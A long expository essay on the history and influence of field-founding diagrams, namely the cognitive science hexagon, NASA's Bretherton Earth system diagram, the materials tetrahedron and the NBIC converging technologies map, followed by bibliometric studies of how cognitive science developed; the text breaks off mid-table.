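The early courses at least had a common theory to teach. According to the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Newell and Simon's work had made central to the field, intelligence depends on computation over structured symbols. On this view, a person planning a journey manipulates internal symbols for places and routes according to rules, much as a program does. Researchers could study the rules without knowing much about the brain, since different machines can run the same program. They could also ignore most of the person's surroundings.

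Three developments challenged this theory in the 1980s and early 1990s. Neural networks learned to recognize patterns without the explicit rules and symbols that the theory called for. Brain imaging and scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity let researchers study where and when mental processes happen, which made the brain much harder to ignore. Researchers on situated action argued that people often think by using the objects, places and people around them, so studying internal symbols alone misses part of the process. A traveler, for instance, may plan very little and rely on the signs at each station.

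Stillings writes that research on neural networks was the first in the field's short history that did not simply extend earlier work. Teachers could not just add a week on it to the end of a course, because it called into question what they had taught earlier. They had to drop some of the old material and rethink the rest. Most had finished their graduate training before this research appeared, so they also had to learn it, and Stillings asked for money to help them do so.

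UC San Diego had an easier time than most. It had its own cognitive science department, and many of the people behind the revival of neural networks had worked there. Its majors took a year-long sequence in cognitive neuroscience and another in modeling, in which they programmed both symbolic models and neural networks. The Sloan money that had helped bring Hinton and others to San Diego thus contributed indirectly to making courses elsewhere out of date.

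None of this required anyone to redraw the hexagon. Neural networks belong somewhere between computer science, neuroscience and psychology, and brain imaging belongs between neuroscience and psychology. Anthropologists had been saying for years that thinking depends on its setting. Because the hexagon listed disciplines and did not commit anyone to a theory, it could survive a change of theory, but it was no help to Stillings's colleagues in deciding what to throw out.

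### The hexagon in print

Because the 1978 report remained unpublished, probably few of the people who planned the early degrees had a copy of the figure. It reached a wide readership in 1985 through Gardner's history of the field, *The Mind's New Science*. Stillings and his colleagues published one of the first textbooks in 1987, and others followed in 1988, 1989 and 1990. The foundation had probably spent most of its money by the time teachers could easily show the hexagon to a class.

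Gardner's version, with artificial intelligence at the computing corner, did not please everyone in AI. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, complained mainly that Gardner did not allow AI enough autonomy. His *Review of "The Mind's New Science" by Howard Gardner* (1986) is a two-paragraph computer file that seems to be an unfinished draft.

McCarthy believed that AI has a mathematical core, which studies the relations between a goal-seeking system and the world in which it acts, and in particular which strategies a given kind of world requires. He thought that researchers could discover much about these relations without caring whether the goal-seeker was "a man, a dog, a Martian or a computer program". Any goal-seeker in a maze with many dead ends, for instance, needs some way to keep track of where it has been. On this view, the human mind is one of many cases that AI covers, and AI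 is not a branch of the study of the mind.

In his chapter on AI's early decades, Gardner wrote that many people considered it the central discipline of cognitive science, and the most likely to displace the others. But McCarthy was asking for AI's independence, and no rearrangement of the hexagon could have satisfied him, because any corner makes AI a contributor to another field. He said that many AI scientists shared his view, but those who simulated human thinking, as Newell and Simon did, had good reason to be content with a corner. Gardner's label gave McCarthy more reason to object, since it put the whole of AI in the hexagon and not just some part of computer science.

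The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez made a different criticism. He prints the hexagon at the start of his textbook and calls it one of the most famous images in cognitive science, but says it is "not a very good model". In his opinion, it shows a collection of traditional disciplines and gives no sense of a single enterprise. Philosophers of different schools share certain problems and a commitment to rigorous argument, and psychologists share experimental techniques, but the hexagon shows nothing comparable that cognitive scientists share. He also thought that a committee whose members each summarized their own field had set a poor example for interdisciplinary work.

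His alternative comes from comparing psychology with neuroscience. Psychologists divide their subject by ability, such as memory or social understanding, but nearly all of them study the whole person or animal. Neuroscientists divide theirs by scale, from brain systems several centimeters across down to single molecules. A drawing that gives each discipline one corner hides this difference, so Bermúdez replaces the corners with a three-dimensional space. Its axes are abilities, such as vision, memory, language and problem-solving; techniques, from behavioral experiments through brain scans to recordings from a single neuron; and levels of organization, from the whole nervous system to molecules. A study that scans people's brains while they memorize a list of words would have a position on each axis, and a reader could see which neighboring positions nobody had yet explored.

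Bermúdez's drawing is an improvement for anyone who works with brains or behavior, but its axes leave out other researchers. Its techniques do not include writing a computer simulation, analyzing a grammar, living with a people to learn how they classify plants, or arguing about what a representation is, which are among the main methods of four of the six disciplines on the hexagon. Bermúdez does not exclude these four from cognitive science, and he discusses their work in the text, but a student who had only the drawing might reasonably conclude that cognitive science was a branch of neuroscience with some psychology attached. He presents the drawing as more accurate than the hexagon for the early twenty-first century, and grants that the hexagon may have been adequate for the late 1970s.

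The hexagon's list of disciplines has lasted better as a description of the field than the lines connecting them. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* opens its entry on cognitive science with the same six disciplines, including "artificial intelligence", which suggests that the version of the list with AI in it became the standard one.

### Did the map steer the degrees?

Cognitive science programs began too early for the hexagon to have started them. Stillings dates the first formally organized ones, at the University of Chicago and Hampshire College, to about 1970. He was a professor at Hampshire and so had a reason to remember its program, but his date would have to be wrong by about eight years for the 1978 report to have come first. The hexagon could still have sped up the growth that followed. Testing that would require yearly counts of programs, to see whether the number rose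 faster after 1978 or after Gardner's book in 1985. Stillings gives only the total for 1993 and writes that national surveys did not count cognitive science separately.

The foundation's money is more likely than its map to have encouraged undergraduate programs. Stillings credits the Sloan program's large grants for research centers with helping the field grow in the late 1970s and 1980s. But his sample list of institutions with undergraduate programs omits the University of Massachusetts, which had received Sloan grants. Although the list is incomplete and a research grant need not lead to an undergraduate degree, the omission is a reason not to assume that every university that received Sloan money created a major.

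Anthropology offers the most useful comparison because it had little in its favor besides a corner on the hexagon. If planners had worked from the figure, they would have required a course in anthropology as often as one in philosophy. Stillings doesn't include anthropology in his example of a typical set of requirements or in his list of the main disciplines on which the field draws. Brown's students could choose electives in anthropology, among other fields, and UC San Diego included some material on culture in its core courses. But at Vassar the anthropology department took part because it taught linguistics. Stillings's evidence comes from 15 programs and a workshop, so a census of degree requirements in 2018 provides a firmer check.

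Some areas that the committee left out did well. The committee judged the link between philosophy and neuroscience weak, but Bermúdez points out that it has become a thriving specialty, neurophilosophy, named after Patricia Churchland's 1986 book. Sociology has no corner on the hexagon, but UC San Diego's *Department History* includes sociologists, along with members of all six of the hexagon's disciplines, among the people who discovered common questions there in the decade after 1979. The sociologists were already on campus, and their absence from the hexagon doesn't seem to have excluded them.

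## Three later founding diagrams: Earth system (1986), materials (1989) and converging technologies (2002)

Social scientists who wanted to study the changing planet in the 1980s had a harder time than San Diego's sociologists. The field's best-known map represented people with a single box, and the first international program to adopt the map left that box out.

The map came from NASA, which had lost much of its purpose when the race to the moon ended. *Branding the Earth* (Barton, 2022) describes how the agency turned its attention back to the Earth. Its first plan for a large Earth research program met a hostile reception at an international space conference in 1982, mainly because it lacked a proper scheme for collecting and sharing data. The next year NASA set up an Earth System Sciences Committee to make a better case. Francis Bretherton, an applied mathematician who worked on ocean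 models, chaired it. Its fifteen members covered atmospheric physics and chemistry, oceanography, ecology, geology, geophysics, the study of ice, and the physics of the sun's influence on the Earth. Barton lists no social science among their disciplines.

The committee acknowledged that its sponsor's equipment shaped its plan. In NASA's *Earth system science overview* (1986), it wrote that a strategy for all of Earth science was not yet within reach. It therefore looked first for subjects to which observation from space could contribute most, and then for the ground measurements needed to support that observation. It proposed a fleet of satellites, computer models of the whole planet and an information system to hold the data.

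The committee members who worked on the models had to choose a timescale, because no single model could handle both air turbulence, which lasts seconds, and the formation of mountains, which takes millions of years. They chose decades to centuries, the span that matters most to people now alive, and drew a detailed chart of the processes that operate over it. Few outsiders could read the chart at a glance, so the committee made a simpler version, which scientists later named the Bretherton diagram.

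### Inside the Bretherton diagram

Barton counts fourteen boxes in the simple version, with thin arrows between them. The table lists the main ones, using the labels from a redrawing reproduced in Mooney, Duraiappah and Larigauderie (2013), *Evolution of natural and social science interactions in global change research programs*.

| Part of the diagram | Box | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Outside influences | Sun | The energy that drives weather, oceans and life |
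| Outside influences | Volcanoes | Dust and gases from eruptions |
| Physical climate | Atmospheric physics and dynamics | Winds, clouds and temperature |
| Physical climate | Ocean dynamics | Currents, mixing and surface temperature |
| Physical climate | Terrestrial energy and moisture | Heat and water that the land exchanges with the air |
| Links between the two halves | Global moisture | Water as vapor, liquid and ice |
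| Links between the two halves | Stratospheric chemistry and dynamics | The upper air, including the ozone layer |
| Biogeochemical cycles | Marine biogeochemistry | Ocean life and the carbon it carries to the sea floor |
| Biogeochemical cycles | Terrestrial ecosystems | Forests, grasslands and other life on land |
| Biogeochemical cycles | Soil | Ground that stores nutrients and releases gases |
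| Biogeochemical cycles | Tropospheric chemistry | Reactions among gases in the lower air |
| People | Human activities | Burning fuel, polluting and changing the use of land |
| People | Climate change | The effects that come back to people |

Biogeochemical cycles are the movements of elements such as carbon and nitrogen through air, water, rock and living things. Meteorologists and oceanographers had long studied the physical half of the diagram, while chemists and ecologists had studied the biogeochemical half. The arrows show why the two groups needed each other. When a power station burns coal, for example, the carbon dioxide it releases traps heat in the atmosphere. The warmer air changes the winds, which alter the ocean's currents and so the supply of nutrients to plankton. The plankton then remove more or less carbon dioxide than before, which changes how much heat the air traps.

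The committee meant the boxes to become parts of a computer program. In the detailed chart, each box stood for a group of subroutines and each arrow for information that one group passes to another. The exception was human activity, which the committee wrote was "treated through scenarios", meaning that someone decides in advance how much carbon dioxide people will emit each year and enters the figures into the model. The diagram has an arrow from climate change back to people, but if warming ruined harvests and farmers responded by clearing forest, a scenario fixed beforehand would not include their response.

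This was a reasonable choice for 1986. NASA's committee reported that modelers had only recently managed to join models of the atmosphere and the ocean, so a working model of society was a distant prospect. The committee also called human activity a major cause of change and wanted to compare the results of scenarios, including some in which people chose to guide the planet's future. *The emergence and evolution of Earth System Science* (Steffen, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) lists three influences that leave the human box: carbon dioxide, pollution and changes in land use. The box does not show why people burn coal or clear forests.

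Geologists had a different complaint. The famous diagram reduces what happens underground to a box for volcanoes and places that box outside the system. The committee did draw a second chart for the solid Earth, which covered processes over thousands to millions of years, such as the movement of continents, and it recommended a matching research program.

### Selling a science in one shade of blue

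The hexagon appeared in an unpublished report, whereas NASA's committee knew it had to convince Congress as well as scientists. One member said they must "sell, sell, sell". In 1985 the committee hired Payson Stevens, a designer who had trained in biology and oceanography and had made posters from satellite data for NASA. He gave the project a logo and used the same blue on its reports, slides, folders, letterhead and T-shirts.

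On 26 June 1986 the heads of NASA and two other federal agencies presented the report at a press conference that CNN covered live. A poster behind them showed the diagram printed over a photograph of the whole Earth. Barton thinks the overlay invited viewers to treat the planet and the diagram as interchangeable. The solar astronomer Jack Eddy, who reviewed a draft of the report, admired the committee's work but compared some of the phrasing to "a mayor's proclamation of Guinea Pig Week".

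Bretherton found the diagram useful for recruiting. He later recalled showing it to groups of scientists and telling them, "this is where you fit in!" He could point an ecologist to the box for ecosystems on land and a physical oceanographer to the one for ocean dynamics. Barton therefore sees the simple diagram as a management tool, an organization chart for scientists who worked for different organizations. This is one of the few cases in which a map's author has described using it to change what other researchers thought they belonged to, though his account does not establish that any of them changed their work.

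Some of those involved remembered the diagram better than anything else. The committee published two reports, but Lennard Fisk, a physicist who had sat on it, told an interviewer that he had never been able to find any. He said the diagram had "lived forever".

### Satellites, money and a phrase

The program never reached the scale the committee wanted. Barton mainly blames disagreement among Earth scientists. Geologists and geophysicists objected to the emphasis on timescales of decades to centuries, and some ecologists worried that a program built around satellites would take money from research that did not need them. Others thought the satellites would take too long to build or would use up the entire federal science budget.

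NASA did carry out parts of the plan in a program named Mission to Planet Earth, which Congress first funded in 1989. According to *Global Change Research and NASA's Earth Observing System*, a report to Congress from the early 1990s, Mission to Planet Earth was the largest element of a federal research program on global change that had cost about $3.7 billion by then. This spending is weak evidence that the diagram influenced anyone, because NASA had wanted to build Earth satellites before it formed the committee, and the committee had chosen its priorities with satellites in mind.

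There is better evidence that the diagram influenced language. Barton searched *Science* and *Nature* for the phrase "Earth system". It appeared in *Science* 23 times up to 1985 and 820 times afterwards, and in *Nature* 43 times and then 2,407 times. The timing fits the 1986 campaign, but in the same year the International Council for Science, a federation of scientific bodies, decided to start the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme to study how living things and the physical planet affect each other. In Future Earth's *The Evolution of Earth System Science*, a former head of that program gives it much of the credit for making the idea of an integrated Earth seem self-evident. He had led it for six years and was writing as it prepared to close, so he may have been generous. The two causes are hard to separate because some of the same people were involved. For example, the ecological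 modeler Berrien Moore served on NASA's committee and was chairing the international program by 2000.

The diagram has had less effect on teaching. Barton found that only a few universities offer graduate training in Earth system science, and only a few journals have the phrase in their titles. Steffen and colleagues, who helped build the field, write that interdisciplinary programs emerged in many universities around the world, but they agree that universities kept their traditional faculties.

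### People outside the system

The international program's planners excluded the social sciences before the diagram appeared. According to Mooney and colleagues, American scientists began planning the program at a workshop in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1983, four months before NASA's committee first met. At a larger symposium in Ottawa in 1984, only one contribution directly concerned the human causes of global change, and the organizers put it at the end. The geographer Robert Kates remarked on the lack of social scientists. The organizers thought that bringing physical scientists and biologists together was challenge enough. Yet a speech about human impacts by the geochemist William Fyfe seems to have persuaded the delegates to go on planning.

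The planners named the result "a study of global change", using "a" to signal that other studies would have to cover the rest, and they stated that the social sciences lay outside it. For its framework they used a streamlined version of NASA's diagram and left out the human causes. The diagram did not cause the exclusion of the social sciences. NASA's committee had included one box for people, which the planners could have kept, but they had already decided on the exclusion.

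Social scientists responded with their own map, the Social Process Diagram. A working group led by William Kuhn drew population, production, economic and political systems and human behavior as its main parts, and made the global environment a small box at the side. The International Social Science Council approved a program to go with it, the Human Dimensions Programme, in 1990, but the program was short of money and had two competing offices, in Barcelona and Geneva. It recovered only in 1996, when the German geographer Eckart Ehlers secured funding and an office in Bonn and cut its seven research priorities to three.

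Mooney and colleagues print a redrawn Bretherton diagram marked with the initials of the programs responsible for its parts. The World Climate Research Programme has the physical half, the Geosphere-Biosphere Programme the biogeochemical half, and the Human Dimensions Programme the box for human activities. Kates disliked this arrangement and thought the separate programs had divided up a problem they should have treated as a whole.

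Social scientists first entered the natural scientists' programs by studying the human effects that the diagram showed as arrows. In 1988, planners of the American research program proposed four social topics: changes in land use, the flow of materials and energy through industry, the usefulness of research to decision-makers, and institutions for managing the environment. They later gave priority to land use and industry, which produce the outputs of the diagram's human box: cleared land, carbon dioxide and pollution. The diagram has no arrows for institutions or useful knowledge. It may not have influenced the choice, however, since the planners may simply have wanted figures that a climate model could use.

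Research on land use followed a similar path internationally. Ecologists in the Geosphere-Biosphere Programme were building vegetation models but lacked information on where people would clear forest or plant crops, so the program started a joint project with the social scientists. Researchers pooled local case studies from around the world to find out what drives deforestation and the spread of farmland. The project went well beyond supplying numbers for the models, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues also used it to study how communities govern shared land.

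Mooney and colleagues think that the way natural scientists posed the problem kept many others away. If the question is how to keep warming below two degrees, economists can estimate what each measure would cost. An anthropologist might prefer to ask how a warming climate will change people's beliefs and ethics, but the diagram has no box for the answer. The same problem arose in a later research program in the Amazon. According to *Taking things public*, the program's diagram joined six components with arrows and left human dimensions unconnected. Some participants took this to recognize that societies are not systems of the same kind, and others thought that the human questions stood above the rest. Few social scientists had helped design the program, which limited the discussion.

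In 2001 the four international programs met in Amsterdam and called for a new system of science to integrate the natural and social sciences. They formed a partnership, and in 2007 its sponsors began a review that found its structure inadequate. The sponsors then launched Future Earth, a ten-year initiative that replaced three of the programs in 2015. Mauser, Klepper and colleagues (2013) explain in *Transdisciplinary global change research* that its planners wanted natural and social scientists to define the research questions together. This answers the old complaint that one side chose the problems and then asked the other for help.

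Steffen and colleagues redrew the diagram in 2020. They replaced the human box with a sphere in which energy systems drive production and consumption, and culture, values, institutions and knowledge shape both. Arrows run both ways between this sphere and the rest of the planet. But they concede that large climate models still treat people as an outside force, much as the committee did in 1986, and that understanding of the Earth system remains mostly physical and biological. A later review, *Reflections on the past and future of whole Earth system science*, mentions research on models that include "even human dynamics", which suggests that such models are still unusual. The humanities have had even less of a place. EnviroSociety's *The “Three Cultures” Problem in Global Change Research* (2015) quotes a list of the "essential" disciplines for a more socially aware science of global change,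 which runs from economic geography to industrial ecology and includes no humanities discipline.

### The materials tetrahedron

Materials science had university departments long before its 1989 diagram. Metallurgists, ceramists and polymer chemists traditionally worked apart, although they faced many of the same questions. In the 1950s Northwestern University was among the first to turn its metallurgy department into a materials science department. From 1960 the US Defense Department's research agency funded interdisciplinary materials laboratories at several universities, and the National Science Foundation took over these laboratories in the early 1970s. In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences defined the field as the study of how the composition, structure and processing of materials relate to their properties and uses.

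The materials diagram comes from *Materials Science and Engineering for the 1990s* (1989), a report by the National Research Council, the arm of the National Academies that advises the government. The committee, led by Praveen Chaudhari of IBM and Merton Flemings of MIT, drew a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, and put one element of the field at each corner: structure and composition, properties, synthesis and processing, and performance. Its six edges connect every pair of corners, so this map has no missing lines, unlike the hexagon.

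A kitchen knife shows how the corners depend on one another. A smith processes the steel by heating it and plunging it into water. The sudden cooling changes the steel's structure by trapping carbon atoms in a strained arrangement. That structure determines its properties, making it hard but brittle. Gentle reheating makes the steel tougher but slightly softer. Performance is how well the knife works in a kitchen, where it may hold a fine edge but rust. Engineers can measure hardness on a sample in an afternoon, but performance depends on how people use the object.

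The committee had a policy reason for giving processing a corner of the diagram. Its members thought American researchers had neglected the making of materials, at a time when American manufacturers were losing ground to Japanese ones. In 1992 the government announced a research program on advanced materials and processing. The report may have influenced this funding, but worry about Japanese competition could also explain it.

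The best evidence that the four elements became part of engineering training comes from ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees. Its criteria for materials programs require graduates to understand "the four major elements of the field: structure, properties, processing, and performance". ABET was using this wording by the early 2000s, more than a decade after the report. A department that taught no processing would risk its accreditation, and an engineer without an accredited degree may have trouble getting a professional license. None of the maps considered so far had a similar rule requiring programs to teach its elements.

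The rule is better evidence that the four-element scheme was enforced than that the diagram steered the field. Professional societies propose the criteria for their own fields, and the society responsible for this one consists largely of materials engineers, some of whom teach in the departments concerned. They already thought in these terms, as the 1974 definition shows. ABET's wording also drops the committee's "synthesis" and "composition", so it may have come from common classroom usage. The diagram probably helped to fix the number of elements at four and to give processing equal rank with structure. Finding out whether it did more would require comparing ABET's criteria from before and after 1989.

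The tetrahedron's omissions did the field little harm. It leaves out the microscopes and other instruments that reveal a material's structure, so many textbooks add "characterization" in the middle. It also has no corner for computer modeling, and ABET asks for computational methods in addition to the four elements. Since the corners are not disciplines, professors had no reason to feel that theirs had been left out.

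### Converging technologies

The map of converging technologies came out of a workshop that the National Science Foundation and the US Department of Commerce held in December 2001 on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), became known for the fields' initials, NBIC. Its editors, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, both worked at the foundation. Roco was also a chief organizer of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal program that had begun shortly before.

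The argument for joining these four fields starts from size. A nanometer is a billionth of a meter, a few atoms across, and at this scale a strand of DNA and the smallest parts of a computer chip are similar kinds of object. The editors reasoned that if engineers can build at that scale, they can connect living tissue with electronics, and cognitive scientists can tell them what the brain would do with the connection. In one contributor's division of labor, cognitive scientists would think of a thing, nanotechnologists would build it, biologists would put it into practice, and computer specialists would monitor and control it. The report predicted direct links between brains and machines, better health in old age and sharper senses, many of them within about twenty years.

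Cognitive science, itself a doubtful combination of disciplines in 1978, became one corner of a larger combination. The editors did not ask whether the disciplines within it agreed on what cognitive science would contribute. Anthropology and philosophy, which each had a corner of the hexagon, could enter only as parts of "cognitive science", although both have long been interested in questions that a plan to alter human abilities raises.

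The European Commission asked a group of experts for their own view, which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann wrote up in *Converging Technologies – Shaping the Future of European Societies* (2004). The group kept the idea of convergence but rejected the goal of improving individual performance. It proposed that Europeans first agree on common aims and then choose the technologies, with social scientists and humanities scholars involved from the start. It also preferred technology that serves the mind to technology that re-engineers it. The group therefore set no closed list of fields. Any discipline could take part if a shared goal needed it, but this left universities without a syllabus to copy.

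Few departments or degrees followed. No major American university appears to have created a department for the four fields together. Nanotechnology, biotechnology and computing each had their own money, journals and students, and a researcher in one could work with another without joining a new field. The clearest successor is in Russia, where the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology opened a faculty of nano-, bio-, information and cognitive technologies around 2009 with the Kurchatov Institute, a state research center. The combination is unusual enough that the name almost certainly derives from the American report. Seoul National University opened a graduate school of convergence science and technology in 2009, after the South Korean government had made convergence a policy, but the school's name includes none of the four fields.

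American research policy later kept the word "convergence" but mostly dropped the four fields in the 2002 diagram. In 2016 the National Science Foundation made "convergence research" one of its priorities for future investment and defined it as deep integration of disciplines around a specific problem, without specifying which disciplines.

### Sponsors, rules and omissions

| | Earth system | Materials | Converging technologies |
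|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | NASA | National Research Council | National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce; European Commission for the reply |
| What it mapped | Parts of the planet and the flows between them | Four aspects of any material | Four fields of research and technology |
| What enforced it | International programs that divided the work along its lines | Accreditation criteria for engineering degrees | Little in the US; a few institutions abroad |
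| What its omissions cost | Decades of delay in bringing in social science | Little, since teachers added what they needed | Loss of European support for its aims; no visible academic constituency |

These cases suggest that a map takes hold where an institution already has a use for it, which favors the view that such maps mostly record what exists. The tetrahedron went to people who already ran departments, taught similar courses and controlled their own accreditation. Bretherton's committee had no departments to work through, but an international program was about to start and needed a way to divide its work. Roco and Bainbridge had neither departments nor such a program, and their four fields could each carry on alone. Official sponsorship cannot explain the difference in results, because all three maps had it. Publicity doesn't explain it either, because NASA put far more effort into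 publicity than the National Research Council did, and NASA's diagram reached fewer degree programs.

The diagrams' influence on research is easier to see in what they left out. Social scientists could still take part in global change research after the Bretherton diagram, but for years they had to work on the questions that its "human activities" box and arrows allowed. Topics that fitted an arrow entered the American program before those that did not. If the committee had included an economist and an anthropologist, the box might not have been empty in 1986, and researchers who built on the diagram would have had to decide whether to erase its contents.

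## Counting what became of cognitive science, 1998–2026

Since the 1990s, researchers have counted authors, references, professors and degree requirements in cognitive science. These counts show how far each of the hexagon's six disciplines took part, so the hexagon can now be checked against what happened. Most of the counts cover the Cognitive Science Society, which holds an annual conference, and its journal, *Cognitive Science*.

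### A journal's subtitle and its authors

The journal's subtitle was a small founding map too. In 1977 it listed artificial intelligence, psychology and language. In 1988 the editors changed "language" to "linguistics", added neuroscience and philosophy, and put the list in alphabetical order. In 1997 they added education and anthropology, which completed the hexagon's disciplines, with AI in place of computer science.

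Schunn, Crowley and Okada (1998), in *The Growth of Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society*, examined how well the contents matched the list. They took 221 articles from three five-year periods between 1977 and 1995, leaving out editorials, book reviews and special issues. For each article they recorded the first author's department and whether the article reported a study of behavior, a running computer simulation or both. They also sorted 5,349 references by discipline.

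Psychologists and computer scientists wrote most of the articles in every period. Linguists, philosophers and neuroscientists contributed only occasionally. The one significant change was a rise in authors from cognitive science departments, who wrote almost a fifth of the articles by the early 1990s. Researchers also borrowed more of one another's methods. The share of articles that combined simulations with behavioral data almost doubled between the late 1980s and the early 1990s. At the society's 1995 conference, 57 percent of the papers with several authors had authors from different backgrounds, but that figure comes from a questionnaire that only about a third of authors answered. People who had enjoyed working with another discipline may have been more likely to reply.

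Schunn and colleagues concluded that the society was becoming a separate discipline. Leading members were less positive, and in the same issue Greeno, Clancey and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Efforts to Encourage Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society* that the situation "naturally concerns all of us".

Articles in *Cognitive Science* often cited linguistics, but linguists hardly ever wrote for the journal. Schunn's team looked for an explanation in *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading linguistics journal, and found that its main articles in 1980, 1987 and 1994 never cited *Cognitive Science*. In the same years, between 5 and 19 percent of the articles in *Psychological Review* did. A linguist could expect little recognition from colleagues for publishing in *Cognitive Science*, while a psychologist could expect some.

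The same team extended the count to 2002 in *Cognitive Science: Interdisciplinarity Now and Then* (2005). Computer scientists had made up 41 percent of first authors in the journal's early years, but by 2002 psychologists made up 64 percent. The team thought that many computer scientists had left because the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, founded around 1980, offered them a journal and conference. No first author in the sample came from an anthropology department, although anthropology had been in the journal's subtitle since 1997, and education's small share had not grown. Naming a discipline in the subtitle had evidently not been enough to attract its members, though five years is a short trial. One of the three researchers chaired the 2002 conference and tried to broaden it through invitations, but psychologists still dominated it.

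The team doubted that the size of the disciplines explained this, since the main neuroscience conference attracted about 40,000 people. They put more weight on differences over what counts as good work. Reviewers for the society expected computer models and carefully controlled experiments, not philosophers' arguments or anthropologists' accounts of village life. The team also pointed out that most pairs of disciplines had their own journals, such as the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* for studies joining neuroscience and psychology. Research linking pairs of disciplines, the lines of the hexagon, had flourished, and few people needed a place in the middle where all six met.

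### Thirty years of references

Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2012), in *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level*, used patterns in the references to group sources, so they did not have to assign each one to a discipline. Loet Leydesdorff specialized in bibliometrics, and Robert Goldstone had edited the journal *Cognitive Science*. They took all 904 items the journal published from 1980 onward, which contained 43,952 references, and concentrated on the 218 journals, conference proceedings and other titles cited more than 20 times. They grouped the items into 29 overlapping four-year periods so that a single special issue would not distort the results.

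To draw maps of the sources, they measured how alike two cited journals were. If article *i* cites one journal *xᵢ* times and the other *yᵢ* times, the similarity is the cosine

Σ*xᵢyᵢ* / √(Σ*xᵢ*² · Σ*yᵢ*²).

If three articles cite a psychology journal 4, 2 and 0 times and a computing journal 2, 1 and 0 times, the cosine between the two journals is 10 divided by √(20 · 5), which is 1. This is the maximum, because the two journals' citations are spread across the articles in the same proportions. An anthropology journal that only the third article cites has a cosine of 0 with either. Leydesdorff and Goldstone linked journals whose cosine was above 0.2. They also used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of journals that the same articles tend to cite.

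They distinguished three periods. In the 1980s, authors were building up a shared set of sources from several disciplines, and in the 1990s the journal was interdisciplinary in orientation. In the 2000s its references moved back into cognitive psychology. AI, by contrast, had grown into an integrated specialty. So Schunn's team described the 1990s fairly accurately, but the trend they expected to continue had reversed.

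The journal drew most widely on other disciplines after the Sloan Foundation had probably spent most of the grant money, so the dates do not match closely. People who had attended the Sloan seminars as students may have been publishing by then, but the rise of neural networks, which interested both psychologists and computer scientists, would explain the timing just as well.

The method also favors psychology over fields such as anthropology. After removing rare titles and unpublished theses, Leydesdorff and Goldstone had 24,105 references left, a little over half. Psychologists publish mostly in a limited number of journals, so their sources easily pass a threshold of 20 citations. A scholar who relies on many different books, as anthropologists often do, would barely show up in the results. In an earlier study, the same two researchers also looked at who cited the journal. In 2004 its articles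 drew mainly on psychology and neighboring fields, but researchers in a much wider range of fields, including several related to computing, cited them.

### Four indicators of failure

In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Rafael Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) reached the most pessimistic conclusion about the field, based on two bibliometric indicators and two concerning universities. Núñez works in UC San Diego's cognitive science department, which Donald Norman helped start. Rigoli, Goel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Where is Cognitive Science Now?* that publications alone could not settle the matter. Rigoli had also worked on the 2019 study. The 2020 paper suggested that cognitive science might be a young field that had not yet integrated, in which case the people and courses that would integrate it should already be in place.

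The first indicator was author affiliation in about a thousand articles published in *Cognitive Science* since 2000. Most authors worked in psychology departments, and almost none were anthropologists. Cognitive science departments and programs accounted for less than 10 percent of affiliations. Schunn's team had found almost twice that share in the early 1990s, though they counted only first authors.

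To study citation patterns, Núñez's team compared the journals that cited *Cognitive Science*, or that it cited, in 2000, 2007 and 2014. They used hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar journals first, then joins the resulting groups until all of them form a single tree. The journal increasingly grouped with psychology journals, as Leydesdorff and Goldstone had already found.

The team then looked at the doctoral training of professors in what they identified as the only four departments of cognitive science that awarded PhDs. Most had trained in one of the traditional disciplines. Psychology was overrepresented, the shares of the other disciplines varied widely, and nobody had trained in anthropology. The team noted that professors in a mature field such as mathematics normally hold doctorates in that field. Schunn's team had already found a similar pattern in its conference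 surveys of the mid-1990s, in which 68 percent of authors in cognitive science departments had trained as psychologists, 21 percent as computer scientists and 5 percent as linguists.

Finally, the team examined the requirements of 33 North American universities and colleges that offered a bachelor's degree in cognitive science in 2018.

| Share of required courses explicitly about cognitive science | Number of institutions |
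|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Some, up to a quarter | 11 |
| More than a quarter, up to half | 7 |
| More than half | 8 |

None of the 33 institutions required a course in anthropology, and even the most common subject was missing from the core requirements of at least a fifth of them.

The census has weaknesses. It counted a course as cognitive science only if a cognitive science program listed it or its title included the words. A course called "Language and Thought", taught jointly by a linguist and a psychologist, would not have counted if it was listed under psychology. Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon did much of their work, seems to have the lowest share in the chart of results, but its students may well have learned plenty of cognitive science under other names. Northwestern University, which has a cognitive science program, is not among the 33 institutions, so the list may be incomplete.

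Even so, this is the best available test of whether the hexagon influenced degree programs. Some programs required philosophy but none required anthropology, which confirms the gap in Stillings's smaller sample. Programs do not seem to have treated the hexagon's six disciplines as a checklist.

Núñez and colleagues concluded that psychology had largely absorbed cognitive science, whose disciplines had not merged into an interdisciplinary science. They thought researchers in the other disciplines had lost interest in the field's founding idea, that the mind computes over representations, while cognitive psychologists remained because the idea suited them best. They also pointed out that the word "cognitive" no longer has a single meaning. Cognitive psychology usually means the study of the mind as an information processor, whereas cognitive linguistics arose in the 1980s in opposition to Chomsky,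 whose theory had helped earn linguistics its place among the founding disciplines.

The bibliometric indicators suggest that the field has too little variety, but the degree requirements suggest that its programs have too little in common. If psychology had absorbed the field completely, every program would presumably require a psychology course, and the census shows that some did not. Psychologists dominate the society's journal, but the degrees depend on which departments each university has.

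### Replies about the goal

The paper caused "considerable consternation", Gray (2019) wrote in *Welcome to Cognitive Science*, his introduction to eleven commentaries in the society's other journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*. Several commentators accepted the figures, including Gentner (2019), who agreed in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* that psychology had become "far too dominant". She had earlier counted authors in the first two issues of *Cognitive Science* from selected years and joked that, if the trend continued, psychologists would complete their takeover in 2038. Her reply cites newer figures from Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary Flux and Multiple Research Traditions Within Cognitive Science*, based on the fields people listed when they submitted papers.

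| What the researchers counted | Period | Psychology's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, *Cognitive Science* | 1978 | About 25% | Gentner |
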